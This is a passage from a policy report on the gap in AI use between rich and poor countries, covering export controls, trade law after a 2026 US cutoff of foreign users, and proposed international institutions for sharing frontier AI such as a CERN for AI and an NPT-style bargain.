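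According to Microsoft, the gap in AI use between the Global North and South grew from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 to 12.6 in the second. Relative to its starting level, however, use grew slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent in the North. It is therefore unclear whether the South is falling further behind, but at this pace it will take a very long time to catch up.

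The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) used Anthropic's own records and found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person has about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its Claude use per person. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) studied web traffic to the 60 most-visited AI tools and found that income per person also strongly predicts how fast use grows.

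The gap in the use of frontier models is probably wider than these figures show, because the best models tend to cost more and suit office and software work, which is more common in rich countries.

The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones if current trends continue. It attributes about two-thirds of that gap to wider use of AI in advanced economies, and much of the rest to differences in the kinds of jobs people do.

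### What stops people from using AI

Legal restrictions explain very little of the gap between rich and poor countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT was unavailable in seven UN member states in January 2025, and Claude in nine. These countries included China, Russia and Iran, but hardly any of the world's poorest countries.

The larger obstacles, such as poor access to electricity and the internet, predate AI. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Nearly a third of the region's rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they would need to use AI.

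Connectivity cannot fully explain the gap. Even among people already online, ChatGPT use was about 35 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, according to the World Bank. Slow or expensive connections may account for some of this, and so may the price of the service. Moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or 17 per cent of monthly income per person in Ethiopia. Free versions and falling prices help, but many people also need a better phone, because basic phones are much more common than smartphones in the poorest countries.

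Language matters for AI use even after researchers account for income and internet access. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from. Developers can address this fairly quickly. Microsoft (2026) attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better.

Skills affect how much people gain from AI as well as whether they use it at all. In Kenya, small business owners could ask an AI assistant on WhatsApp for advice about stock, customers and marketing. Only owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice. Subsidizing the assistant alone might have widened the gap between successful and struggling businesses. Education could reduce this problem, and Anthropic (2026) found that people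 use Claude for coursework most in the countries with the lowest incomes.

Simple tools can avoid several of these barriers. In Ghana, students used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor, by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of learning, at about $5 per student. A project like this needs a reliable model and a good local partner, but not the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

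Dennis and colleagues consider whether benefit sharing is redundant because the market may spread AI anyway. That seems largely true for many middle-income countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries produced more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. The market has done much less for low-income countries, where donors would probably achieve more by paying for electricity and internet connections than for AI subscriptions.

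### Offering access in return for safety rules

Under some proposals, countries would adopt common safety standards, allow monitoring and keep high-risk models away from non-members in return for access to frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues compare this bargain to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Every country benefits if dangerous AI is under control, but each would prefer others to bear the burden, so an offer of access might persuade more of them to join.

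The bargain can work only if access is valuable enough to justify accepting the rules, if suppliers can withhold it from countries that refuse, and if each side expects the other to keep its promises.

The value of access to a closed model depends on what a country can already get. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty in return for access would compare the closed model with the best open-weight one. If it needed a model to help defend a national bank, the difference might justify signing, but only until the next open release. A country with few internet connections would get little from either model, so it might accept safety rules more readily in return for servers or power lines than for model access.

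Another problem is that the countries that want access are often not the ones whose promises matter most. Malawi has no frontier developer, so a promise to develop frontier models safely would not require it to give anything up or make anyone safer. China's promise would matter a great deal, but it has less reason to make one in return for access because it already has its own models. The bargain makes most sense for countries in between, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and models and could offer to inspect their data centres and stop chip smuggling.

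The United States already makes a version of this offer, since BIS considers a country's cooperation on export controls when deciding on chip licences. The conditions concern China's access to chips rather than AI safety, but the United States is similarly using access as an inducement. Dennis and colleagues warn of a coercive form of this, in which a powerful state restricts technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Malaysian companies could buy many of these chips without a licence before November, so the Malaysian government might well see the American rule as coercive.

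Suppliers can withhold hosted access and new chips from individual countries, but not open weights or repairs to shared software, such as those from Glasswing. As long as Chinese companies publish models that are nearly as good and attach no safety conditions, a government that rejects the American terms can download one. Before either the United States or China could exclude a country from advanced AI for long, the two would probably have to agree on the conditions and stop their own developers from releasing comparable open models. China's draft export controls could make that possible, but its ministries currently promise automatic licences for open releases.

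The hardest assumption to accept is that both sides would keep their promises. If the supplier offers hosted access, it can punish a country that breaks the rules, but the same control lets it cut off one that has kept them, as Britain found in June. If the supplier hands over weights or chips instead, the country can rely on them but has less reason to keep following the rules.

Delivering the benefits in stages would reduce this problem. A supplier could ship chips each year after inspectors had visited the recipient country's data centres. Each side would risk only one year's cooperation, and the recipient would keep wanting the next shipment because chips age quickly. This would probably work better for chips than for models, since inspectors can count chips.

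A bargain might increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap between leading and lagging countries, encouraging a lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing profits or medicines carries less of this risk.

### Genetic resources and vaccines

Countries have tried similar bargains before. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that international benefit sharing has had mixed results and has rarely changed the balance of power. It points out that poorer countries usually get no share of the benefits when researchers in rich countries use their genetic resources.

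The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty in force since 2014, was supposed to correct this. A company that wants to study a plant from a member country may need the government's permission and must agree to share any benefits. Here the poorer country often controls the resource and the richer one wants access, which is the reverse of the situation with AI.

The protocol has produced some payments, but many contracts are private, so there is no reliable global total. One of the clearest successes is in South Africa, which applies the same principle through its own law. In 2019 the rooibos tea industry agreed to pay 1.5 per cent of the price that farmers receive to Khoi and San communities, whose traditional knowledge of the plant it had used. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000), which is useful to the communities but small compared with what people hoped such agreements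 would raise.

The protocol also has a gap that resembles the problem with open weights. Once scientists publish a plant's genetic sequence in a public database, a company can often work from the sequence without asking for the plant, and the country loses most of its bargaining power. In February 2025 members of the wider biodiversity treaty opened the Cali Fund to deal with this. They ask large companies that use such sequences to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. Payment is voluntary, and the fund raised almost nothing in its first months, which is discouraging for proposals that rely on AI companies to share their profits voluntarily.

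COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. It supplied about three-quarters of the doses that low-income countries received, so many people there would have waited much longer without it.

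The delay had two main causes that would also threaten an AI scheme. Rich countries had already bought most of the early supply from manufacturers. COVAX also relied heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India, and when infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports, which donors' money could not make up for. Delays could do even more harm with AI, because a model that arrives a year late may be worse than one people can download for free.

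### Whether sharing deepens dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that AI benefit sharing is on course to reinforce the power of the United States and China. Each has an interest in gaining influence through its aid, and recipients face pressure to choose between them. Dennis and colleagues share some of this concern. A donor could require a country to use one company's cloud or forbid it to develop a competing model, and later threaten to withdraw its help. They note that restrictive intellectual property terms in many climate technology projects made it harder for recipients to adapt what they had received.

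The usual reply to concerns about dependence is that refusing help doesn't make a country independent. A ministry that turns down subsidised access to Claude will probably pay full price for it or use a Chinese model. That is a reasonable answer for a country that has already compared the alternatives, but a weaker one for a country about to build its tax system or hospital records around a free service, because leaving that service later can be expensive.

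Donors can avoid much of the problem by choosing what they give. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for specific purposes such as health and farming. Fibre-optic cables, for example, work with any company's model. The World Bank advises countries to make their systems work with several providers and to adapt existing models to local languages and needs. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION show that regions can adapt models this way without training a frontier model.

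Recipients could also ask for more. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use the size of its market to negotiate for poorer countries as well as itself. India has more influence than Malawi, but the assurances it sought from Washington in June were about its own access. An African or Latin American group that bought AI services together might represent poorer countries more reliably, since its members would be negotiating for themselves.

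## What existing international bodies and agreements provide

A country that can't get what it needs from a supplier can also turn to international bodies. Some states coordinate export restrictions, others pool computing power, and almost every government takes part in talks about AI. Trade treaties limit some kinds of export ban. A hospital in London or Montevideo would gain most from a body that could order a supplier to keep providing a model.

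### Joint export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main forum for coordinating export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member, nor are Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where companies make, trade or house many of the world's AI chips.

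The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of items to control. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, so a member that refuses a sale can't stop another from making it. The members decide by consensus (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*), so a single member can block a new entry on the lists.

The lists do not cover AI chips as such. They cover fast computers, but they measure speed on 64-bit numbers. That measure suits weather forecasting better than AI, because AI chips mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In 2025 the members changed entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and removed some underwater lights. The chair's account of the year mentions neither AI chips nor AI models. The members are due to meet again in December 2026.

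The entry on the lists closest to AI models dates from 2013 and covers tools for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. Mythos 5 can write such software, but the entry applies only to tools specially designed for the purpose, so it would probably not cover a general-purpose model. The lists also exclude software that is already public, so the published weights of Kimi K3 would probably stay uncontrolled even if the members added AI models.

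The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia's membership makes an agreement there on AI chips unlikely. Russia has already blocked controls on several emerging technologies, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). In May 2025, the EU's member states responded by accepting controls among themselves, which the European Commission then added to the EU's own list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the Commission describes the latest additions as commitments accepted within Wassenaar, although its members did not adopt them by consensus.

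National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) gives the thresholds at which the EU controls chip exports. The list already covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, and an H100 is well above that threshold. Since 20 November 2026 it has also covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need an export licence if that area were 600 square millimetres (a density of 6.7), but not if it were 800 (a density of 5).

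The United States sets the most important chip controls by itself and presses other countries to help enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented compute, warns that officials will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. A body that decides by consensus would probably have adopted a milder rule, but Malaysia would not have had a vote there either.

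### Shared computers and United Nations funding

Europe has the largest international scheme for sharing computing power. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body in Luxembourg, buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and more than 30 participating countries. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about 7 billion euros. It has helped pay for JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and has selected 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time, training and advice to researchers and companies. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares public AI programmes in nine places, and only the EU's belongs to more than one country.

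EuroHPC gives its users computing time, not a frontier model. A start-up can apply for up to 50,000 chip-hours free of charge through its faster route. On H100-class chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that is about 7 × 10^22 operations, so reaching 10^26 would take about 1,400 such awards. One award would still be more than enough to adapt an open-weight model to Polish medical records.

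JUPITER as a whole is much more powerful. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and by the same calculation it could reach 10^26 operations in about four months if it did nothing else. Europe could do a large training run on a public machine, but it would have to turn away all the scientists who use JUPITER for climate and medical research.

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) tries to extend this kind of help to poorer countries. Switzerland's foreign ministry and its two federal institutes of technology launched it in January 2024, with partners including Data Science Africa and the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI. Researchers whose projects serve the public can get expert help and time on the partners' machines, such as Switzerland's Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The network started with a few pilot projects and can offer only the time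 its partners can spare, so it might meet the needs of a crop scientist in Malawi but not those of a hospital that wanted a model available every day.

Swiss researchers have also used Alps to train a model, Apertus, and published its weights, code and training data methods in September 2025. It is not a frontier model: its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. But anyone can download it, which is more than EuroHPC's computing awards provide.

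The United Nations has so far offered mostly training, advice and resolutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) lists two General Assembly resolutions on sharing AI's benefits, one of them on building poorer countries' capacity. Neither is binding. Secretary-General António Guterres then issued a report on voluntary ways to fund the work, and in February 2026 he was still asking for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI. That would be a large sum for training and local data. If the fund spent it all on computing, it could buy one cluster of 60,000 to 100,000 chips for the whole developing world, but this would not include a frontier model to run on it.

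The UN also supports a public register of "digital public goods", open software and data that help with its development goals. A health ministry could in principle use it to find a suitable model that somebody had already checked. But no AI system has yet qualified for the register, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study with funding from the Asian Development Bank.

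### Talks and declarations

Governments have created more forums for discussing AI than for supplying it.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces | Promise on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Annual reports | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Meetings and a summary by the co-chairs | None that binds |
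| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the result | A declaration and a charter on spreading AI | A "voluntary and non-binding" framework |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and shared methods | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Still being set up | Cooperation "for the benefit of all humanity" |

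The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It scheduled the first two meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. A small country that can't afford its own experts can still use the panel's work to check what a developer tells it in negotiations. The United States is less likely to act on the findings because of its opposition.

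The Indian summit's declaration had broader support, with the United States, China and Britain all endorsing it. They took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. Some developers committed at the summit to share information about how people use their models and to test them in more languages, but they did not commit to keep supplying anyone. The United States therefore did not break any promise it had made in New Delhi when it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 four months later.

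The institutes' network is more technical. The United States convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and Kenya was the only African founding member. Members have since run joint tests of AI agents and of models in different languages. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network can't require a developer to provide a model, and each institute has to arrange its own access for testing. But members can learn from one another how to test open-weight models, for example before a hospital adopts one.

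The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could eventually do more, because China, its host, has frontier models to offer. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. The total was 38 by November, and the United States has not joined.

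WAICO will be independent of the UN, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the aims as cooperation, global governance and the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI, but mentions no duty to supply chips or models.

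China was the first signatory to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua that China would keep working to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. The most specific benefit promised so far is help with technology exports. A Tanzanian university, for example, might get a licence for a restricted Chinese model sooner, but the Chinese government would still decide whether to grant it.

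Regional groups have gone no further. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI by the leaders of China, Russia and seven other countries. Under the declaration, each member decides whether to provide resources for joint projects. India belongs to the organisation, but the declaration does not name it.

### Trade law and the June directive

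Unlike these forums, world trade rules can bind a supplier's government. Whether they help depends first on what the government has cut off. Chips are goods, and under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) a member of the World Trade Organization normally can't ban or limit exports of goods to another member.

Importing countries have won a case under this rule. In March 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan complained about China's export quotas on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. They won the final ruling in August 2014, and China ended the quotas in January 2015. Countries that import AI chips could bring a similar case, but the rare earths case took nearly three years to end the quotas, which is longer than a generation of AI chips stays at the frontier.

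Hosted access to a model is a service, so it comes under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS has no equivalent rule against limiting exports and mainly protects companies that want to sell into foreign markets. In June the United States stopped an American company from serving British customers. Britain might have had a good case under GATS if the United States had instead kept a British AI company from serving American customers.

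Britain would have had trouble finding a rule that Lutnick's letter of 12 June broke. GATS forbids a government to favour one foreign country's services or suppliers over another's, but the letter covered people from every foreign country and restricted an American supplier. GATS also requires governments to administer general measures reasonably and impartially in the sectors they have opened to trade. Britain could have argued that an unexplained ban with immediate effect was unreasonable, but the United States would have answered that a letter to one company is not a general measure.

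A narrower claim might have had a better chance. Suppose a British security company relies on Mythos 5 to test networks for American banks. Between 26 and 30 June, its American competitors on the approved list could use the model, but the company could not. If the United States had promised to treat foreign suppliers in that sector as well as its own, this would look like a breach. But the claim would protect only the company's sales to American customers, and would not help a hospital in Leeds that had lost Fable 5.

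The United States could also invoke national security. Under GATS, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including when supplying a military establishment or in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATT has a similar exception. The United States maintains that only the government invoking the exception can judge whether it applies.

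In a 2019 case that Ukraine brought against Russia, a trade panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they saw no emergency serious enough. On this reasoning, the United States could probably defend cutting off Russian users of Fable 5. It would be much harder to show an emergency that justified cutting off Britain, whose institute had helped test the model, unless the panel accepted that Anthropic could not tell British users from Russian ones.

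Even a clear win would have come too late, because Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days and a trade dispute usually takes more than a year. A government that loses has to change its policy but does not compensate customers for past losses. It can also avoid the result by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges, so an appeal leaves the ruling without legal force. The United States used such appeals to avoid the steel and aluminium rulings.

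Canada has a slightly better argument under its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. In the version signed in 2018, the three governments promised not to stop businesses from sending information across their borders electronically, which arguably covers a model's answer to a Canadian law firm. But the agreement's security exception is broader than the one in GATS, which applies only in listed situations. Canada would probably lose if the United States said that security required the ban.

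No international body can require a developer to supply a frontier model to a foreign customer. The European Commission comes closest, because under EU competition law it can order a dominant company to deal with others. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to connect their software to Windows. To use this power against an AI developer, it would normally have to show that the model was indispensable and that refusing access would eliminate competition, which is difficult while several companies sell similar models. It also cannot make the US government grant an export licence.

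## Proposed institutions for shared access

Researchers have proposed new international bodies to give countries shared access to frontier AI. Some would own or buy models for their members. Others would leave the models with companies and use trade in chips and AI products to reward countries that regulate AI well. None has started work, so we can't judge them on results, but several borrow features from older organisations whose records we know.

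### Buying or building models for countries that lack them

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to people poorly served by the market. It could buy access from existing developers, pay them to build new systems, or train models itself. Member states and development programmes would fund it.

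Suppose Malawi wanted a model that could answer nurses' questions in Chichewa, its most widely spoken language. Few companies would build one for such a small market. The Collaborative could promise to buy a model that passed an agreed test. Gavi, the vaccine partnership on which the proposal partly draws, used $1.5 billion of such promises to speed up the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The Collaborative could also negotiate one price for all its poorer members and pay for training and internet connections.

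Ho and several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which might sell models to the Collaborative, but they acknowledge that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go far beyond lack of access. They also doubt that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes would. That doubt seems justified, given how many people in those countries lack electricity or a suitable phone.

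In a more ambitious version of the proposal, the Collaborative would control a very capable model of its own. It could use the model to repair critical software, give experts an early look at new threats, and offer access to countries that agree to regulate AI responsibly. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of the defensive work through Glasswing and Daybreak, so the main change would be who chooses the beneficiaries. If Uruguay had a vote, for example, a hospital in Montevideo might be more likely to receive help.

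The models best at repairing software are also among the best at attacking it. Ho and colleagues would therefore restrict the movement of weights, and might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. The Collaborative would then face the same choices about whom to trust as Anthropic does now, but they would be harder because some rejected applicants might be paying members.

### A CERN for AI

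Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them alone. Members pay according to national income, share the machines and publish the results.

People use "CERN for AI" for different projects. Ho and colleagues would model an AI Safety Project on CERN. It would have its own computers and engineers and do research, but it would not supply models to anyone. Other proposals would let only one international laboratory train the most powerful models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them. One such laboratory, the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, would have a monopoly on models trained with more than 10^24 operations. The largest Chinese training runs already use about 20 times that many, so governments would have to take over or stop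 the frontier work of many existing companies.

Popa-Fabre and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers" to compete with those companies. These are countries with good researchers and substantial computing power, but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. They would share the cost of training, which doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Popa-Fabre and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. That cluster would cost more than a decade of CERN's budget. If ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay about $2 billion. Germany or Japan could afford that, but the partnership would need a new cluster every year or two to keep up.

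Pooling these countries' existing computers would not be enough for long. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States, though these figures count only clusters that Epoch AI could identify. If all 79,000 worked as one machine at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could do 10^26 operations in about 37 days, but a run of 10^28 operations would take ten years. The European Union's planned gigafactories would help considerably if it builds them on time.

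The proposal's evidence on talent is weaker than it looks. According to the proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That definition would count a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and has no plans to leave.

Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models, but the founders would decide whether to license them, run them from a central service or publish them. Uruguay would probably not be a founder, so the founders' decision would determine whether it had any access to the models.

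Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees a serious flaw in the comparison with CERN. Particle physics has little military use, so rivals can work together and publish their findings. A frontier AI laboratory would have to protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services. It could have to vet researchers' finances and families, and require researchers to work in windowless rooms without their phones. These conditions might lead many of the people the partnership hoped to recruit to stay in California.

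### An allied partnership led by the United States

Belfield concludes that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and Western companies. The closest precedent Belfield offers is the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme in which allies share the cost, make parts and receive aircraft in an order that partly reflects what they paid. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, 11 months before the ban on Anthropic's models.

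The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a pilot model. If that went well, it would build larger clusters, and chip companies might eventually sell their newest products to it first, or only to it. Private developers would then have to join or settle for smaller models. The US government would make the decisions after informing or consulting the allies, and an unhappy ally could leave.

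Belfield expects frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, more than all but a few companies could afford. Belfield accepts that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across scattered sites made such clusters unnecessary. The paper ranks the partnership above purely private or national projects for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility. Current American policy supports the low feasibility ranking, since the American AI Exports Program offers allies finished products but no share in making them.

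Belfield describes two ways to deliver the model. In the first, the partnership would run it centrally, and users in every member state would connect over a network. A hospital in Leeds, for example, would send its requests to an American data centre. The weights would stay at one site under the protection of the US security services, and the operator could spot suspicious use and block an account within minutes. But the US government could cut off all of Britain just as quickly. The hospital would be as exposed as it was in June, even though British taxpayers had helped pay for the model.

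The partnership could instead send the weights to a licensed operator in each member state, which could be a company or a public agency. The operator would adapt the model to local needs and sell access within the country. Belfield compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would check that operators did not copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous purposes. The Leeds hospital would get its answers from a British data centre, so an American order would not by itself stop the service. The US government could still withhold later versions.

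Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If, for illustration, each of 20 sites had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in any year, the chance that at least one would lose them that year would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. One theft would expose every member, and some operators would surely be less careful than others. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to keep out organised criminals, let alone a hostile state.

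The local operator's independence would also depend on its chips. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield discusses chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed certificate. These would help against smuggling. But if the US government issued the certificates, it could switch off the British operator's chips, and the local copy would be no more dependable than the American service. Members could avoid this by requiring several governments to agree before the chips stopped. Belfield suggests similar joint control over starting a training run, so the idea is not technically far-fetched, though it is hard to see why Washington would agree.

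### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the models with their developers and creating an International AI Organization to certify countries for the quality of their AI regulation. The organisation would agree minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. For example, a country might have to license any developer that trains a model with more than 10^24 operations, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A small country could ask the organisation to inspect its companies on its behalf.

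Countries would enforce the standards through trade. If Brazil had a certificate and Argentina did not, Brazil would refuse products containing Argentine AI and would not export AI models or specialised hardware to Argentina. In the strictest version, Brazil would have to pass these restrictions into law to keep its own certificate, so it could not quietly keep trading these goods with Argentina. In most treaties, each member hopes that another will punish violators, and Trager and colleagues think this rule would largely solve that problem. They also admit that the departure of one important state could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the system, and the United States and China are both important enough to do that.

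Certification has worked reasonably well in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, then worked with experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to help the country resolve a serious safety concern. Certifying AI could bring similar help to a small regulator in Malawi. But AI is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether an Argentine company used an uncertified model to design a chair, and anyone can download open weights without passing through customs.

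A certificate would also make a country eligible for access without guaranteeing it. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, and no developer would have to sell to a certified country. Uruguay, for example, could pass every check and still not get Mythos 5. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or a separate body, to share safe AI technology more widely, but that body, like the Collaborative, would need models to share.

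### A bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor large AI projects and promote access to AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, governments would allow large exports of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets members export nuclear material to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards.

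The NPT came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Article VI requires all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article V also promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which turned out to be negligible.

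Non-nuclear states have had mixed results from this bargain. The IAEA helps poorer members with radiotherapy and crop research, but a country that wants a reactor has to find a willing seller. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would hold a common stock of nuclear material for peaceful use. The IAEA instead became mainly an inspectorate with an aid programme, and only much later acquired a small fuel bank. The five nuclear powers still have their weapons. In 2008 the main supplier states also agreed to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, and this gave countries that had kept the rules for decades reason to question what they had gained.

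An AI treaty that copied only the export rule would offer them even less. Malaysia's reward would largely be a return to its position before the November chip rule. The agency Belfield proposes would have a duty to promote access, but the paper leaves what poorer countries could bargain for to further research.

The analogy also fails because the peaceful version of AI is already dangerous and its holder can copy it, which is why a bank of models is riskier than a bank of reactor fuel. An Article IV for AI would therefore spread the capability that the treaty was meant to control. Most countries also gave up little by promising not to build nuclear weapons, because they had no plans to build them, whereas South Korea or France could lose an industry by promising not to train frontier models.

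The politics were also easier in the nuclear case. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the leading states disagree about how to regulate AI. China gains influence by publishing models, so it has less reason to join the United States in withholding them.

Belfield's best argument is that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that broke the rules would soon fall behind. The argument is persuasive for training frontier models but less so for using them, because 16 chips can hold an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3, and an agreement about large shipments would not cover an order that small.

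| Design | Who owns the model | Who may use it | Who pays | Who can be excluded | Protection against misuse and theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developers, or the Collaborative if it trains its own | People in member countries, especially poorer ones | Member states and development programmes | States likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends | Limits on moving weights and on which models it distributes |
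| Bridge-power partnership | The partnership | Members, and others if the founders allow it | Members, in money, computers, data or staff | Non-members | Depends on how the founders choose to deliver the model |
| American-led partnership | The partnership, under American direction | Users in allied countries | The United States, allies and companies | China and other adversaries | One guarded site, plus inspection of any local operators |
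| Certification of countries | Companies, as now | Customers in certified countries, if a company will sell | Customers, as now; governments fund regulation | Uncertified countries | National licences for developers, models and data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Companies, as now | Whoever the owner chooses | Customers, as now; governments fund inspection | Countries that fail the agency's standards | Monitoring of large AI projects and tracking of chips |

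### Designs from 2026

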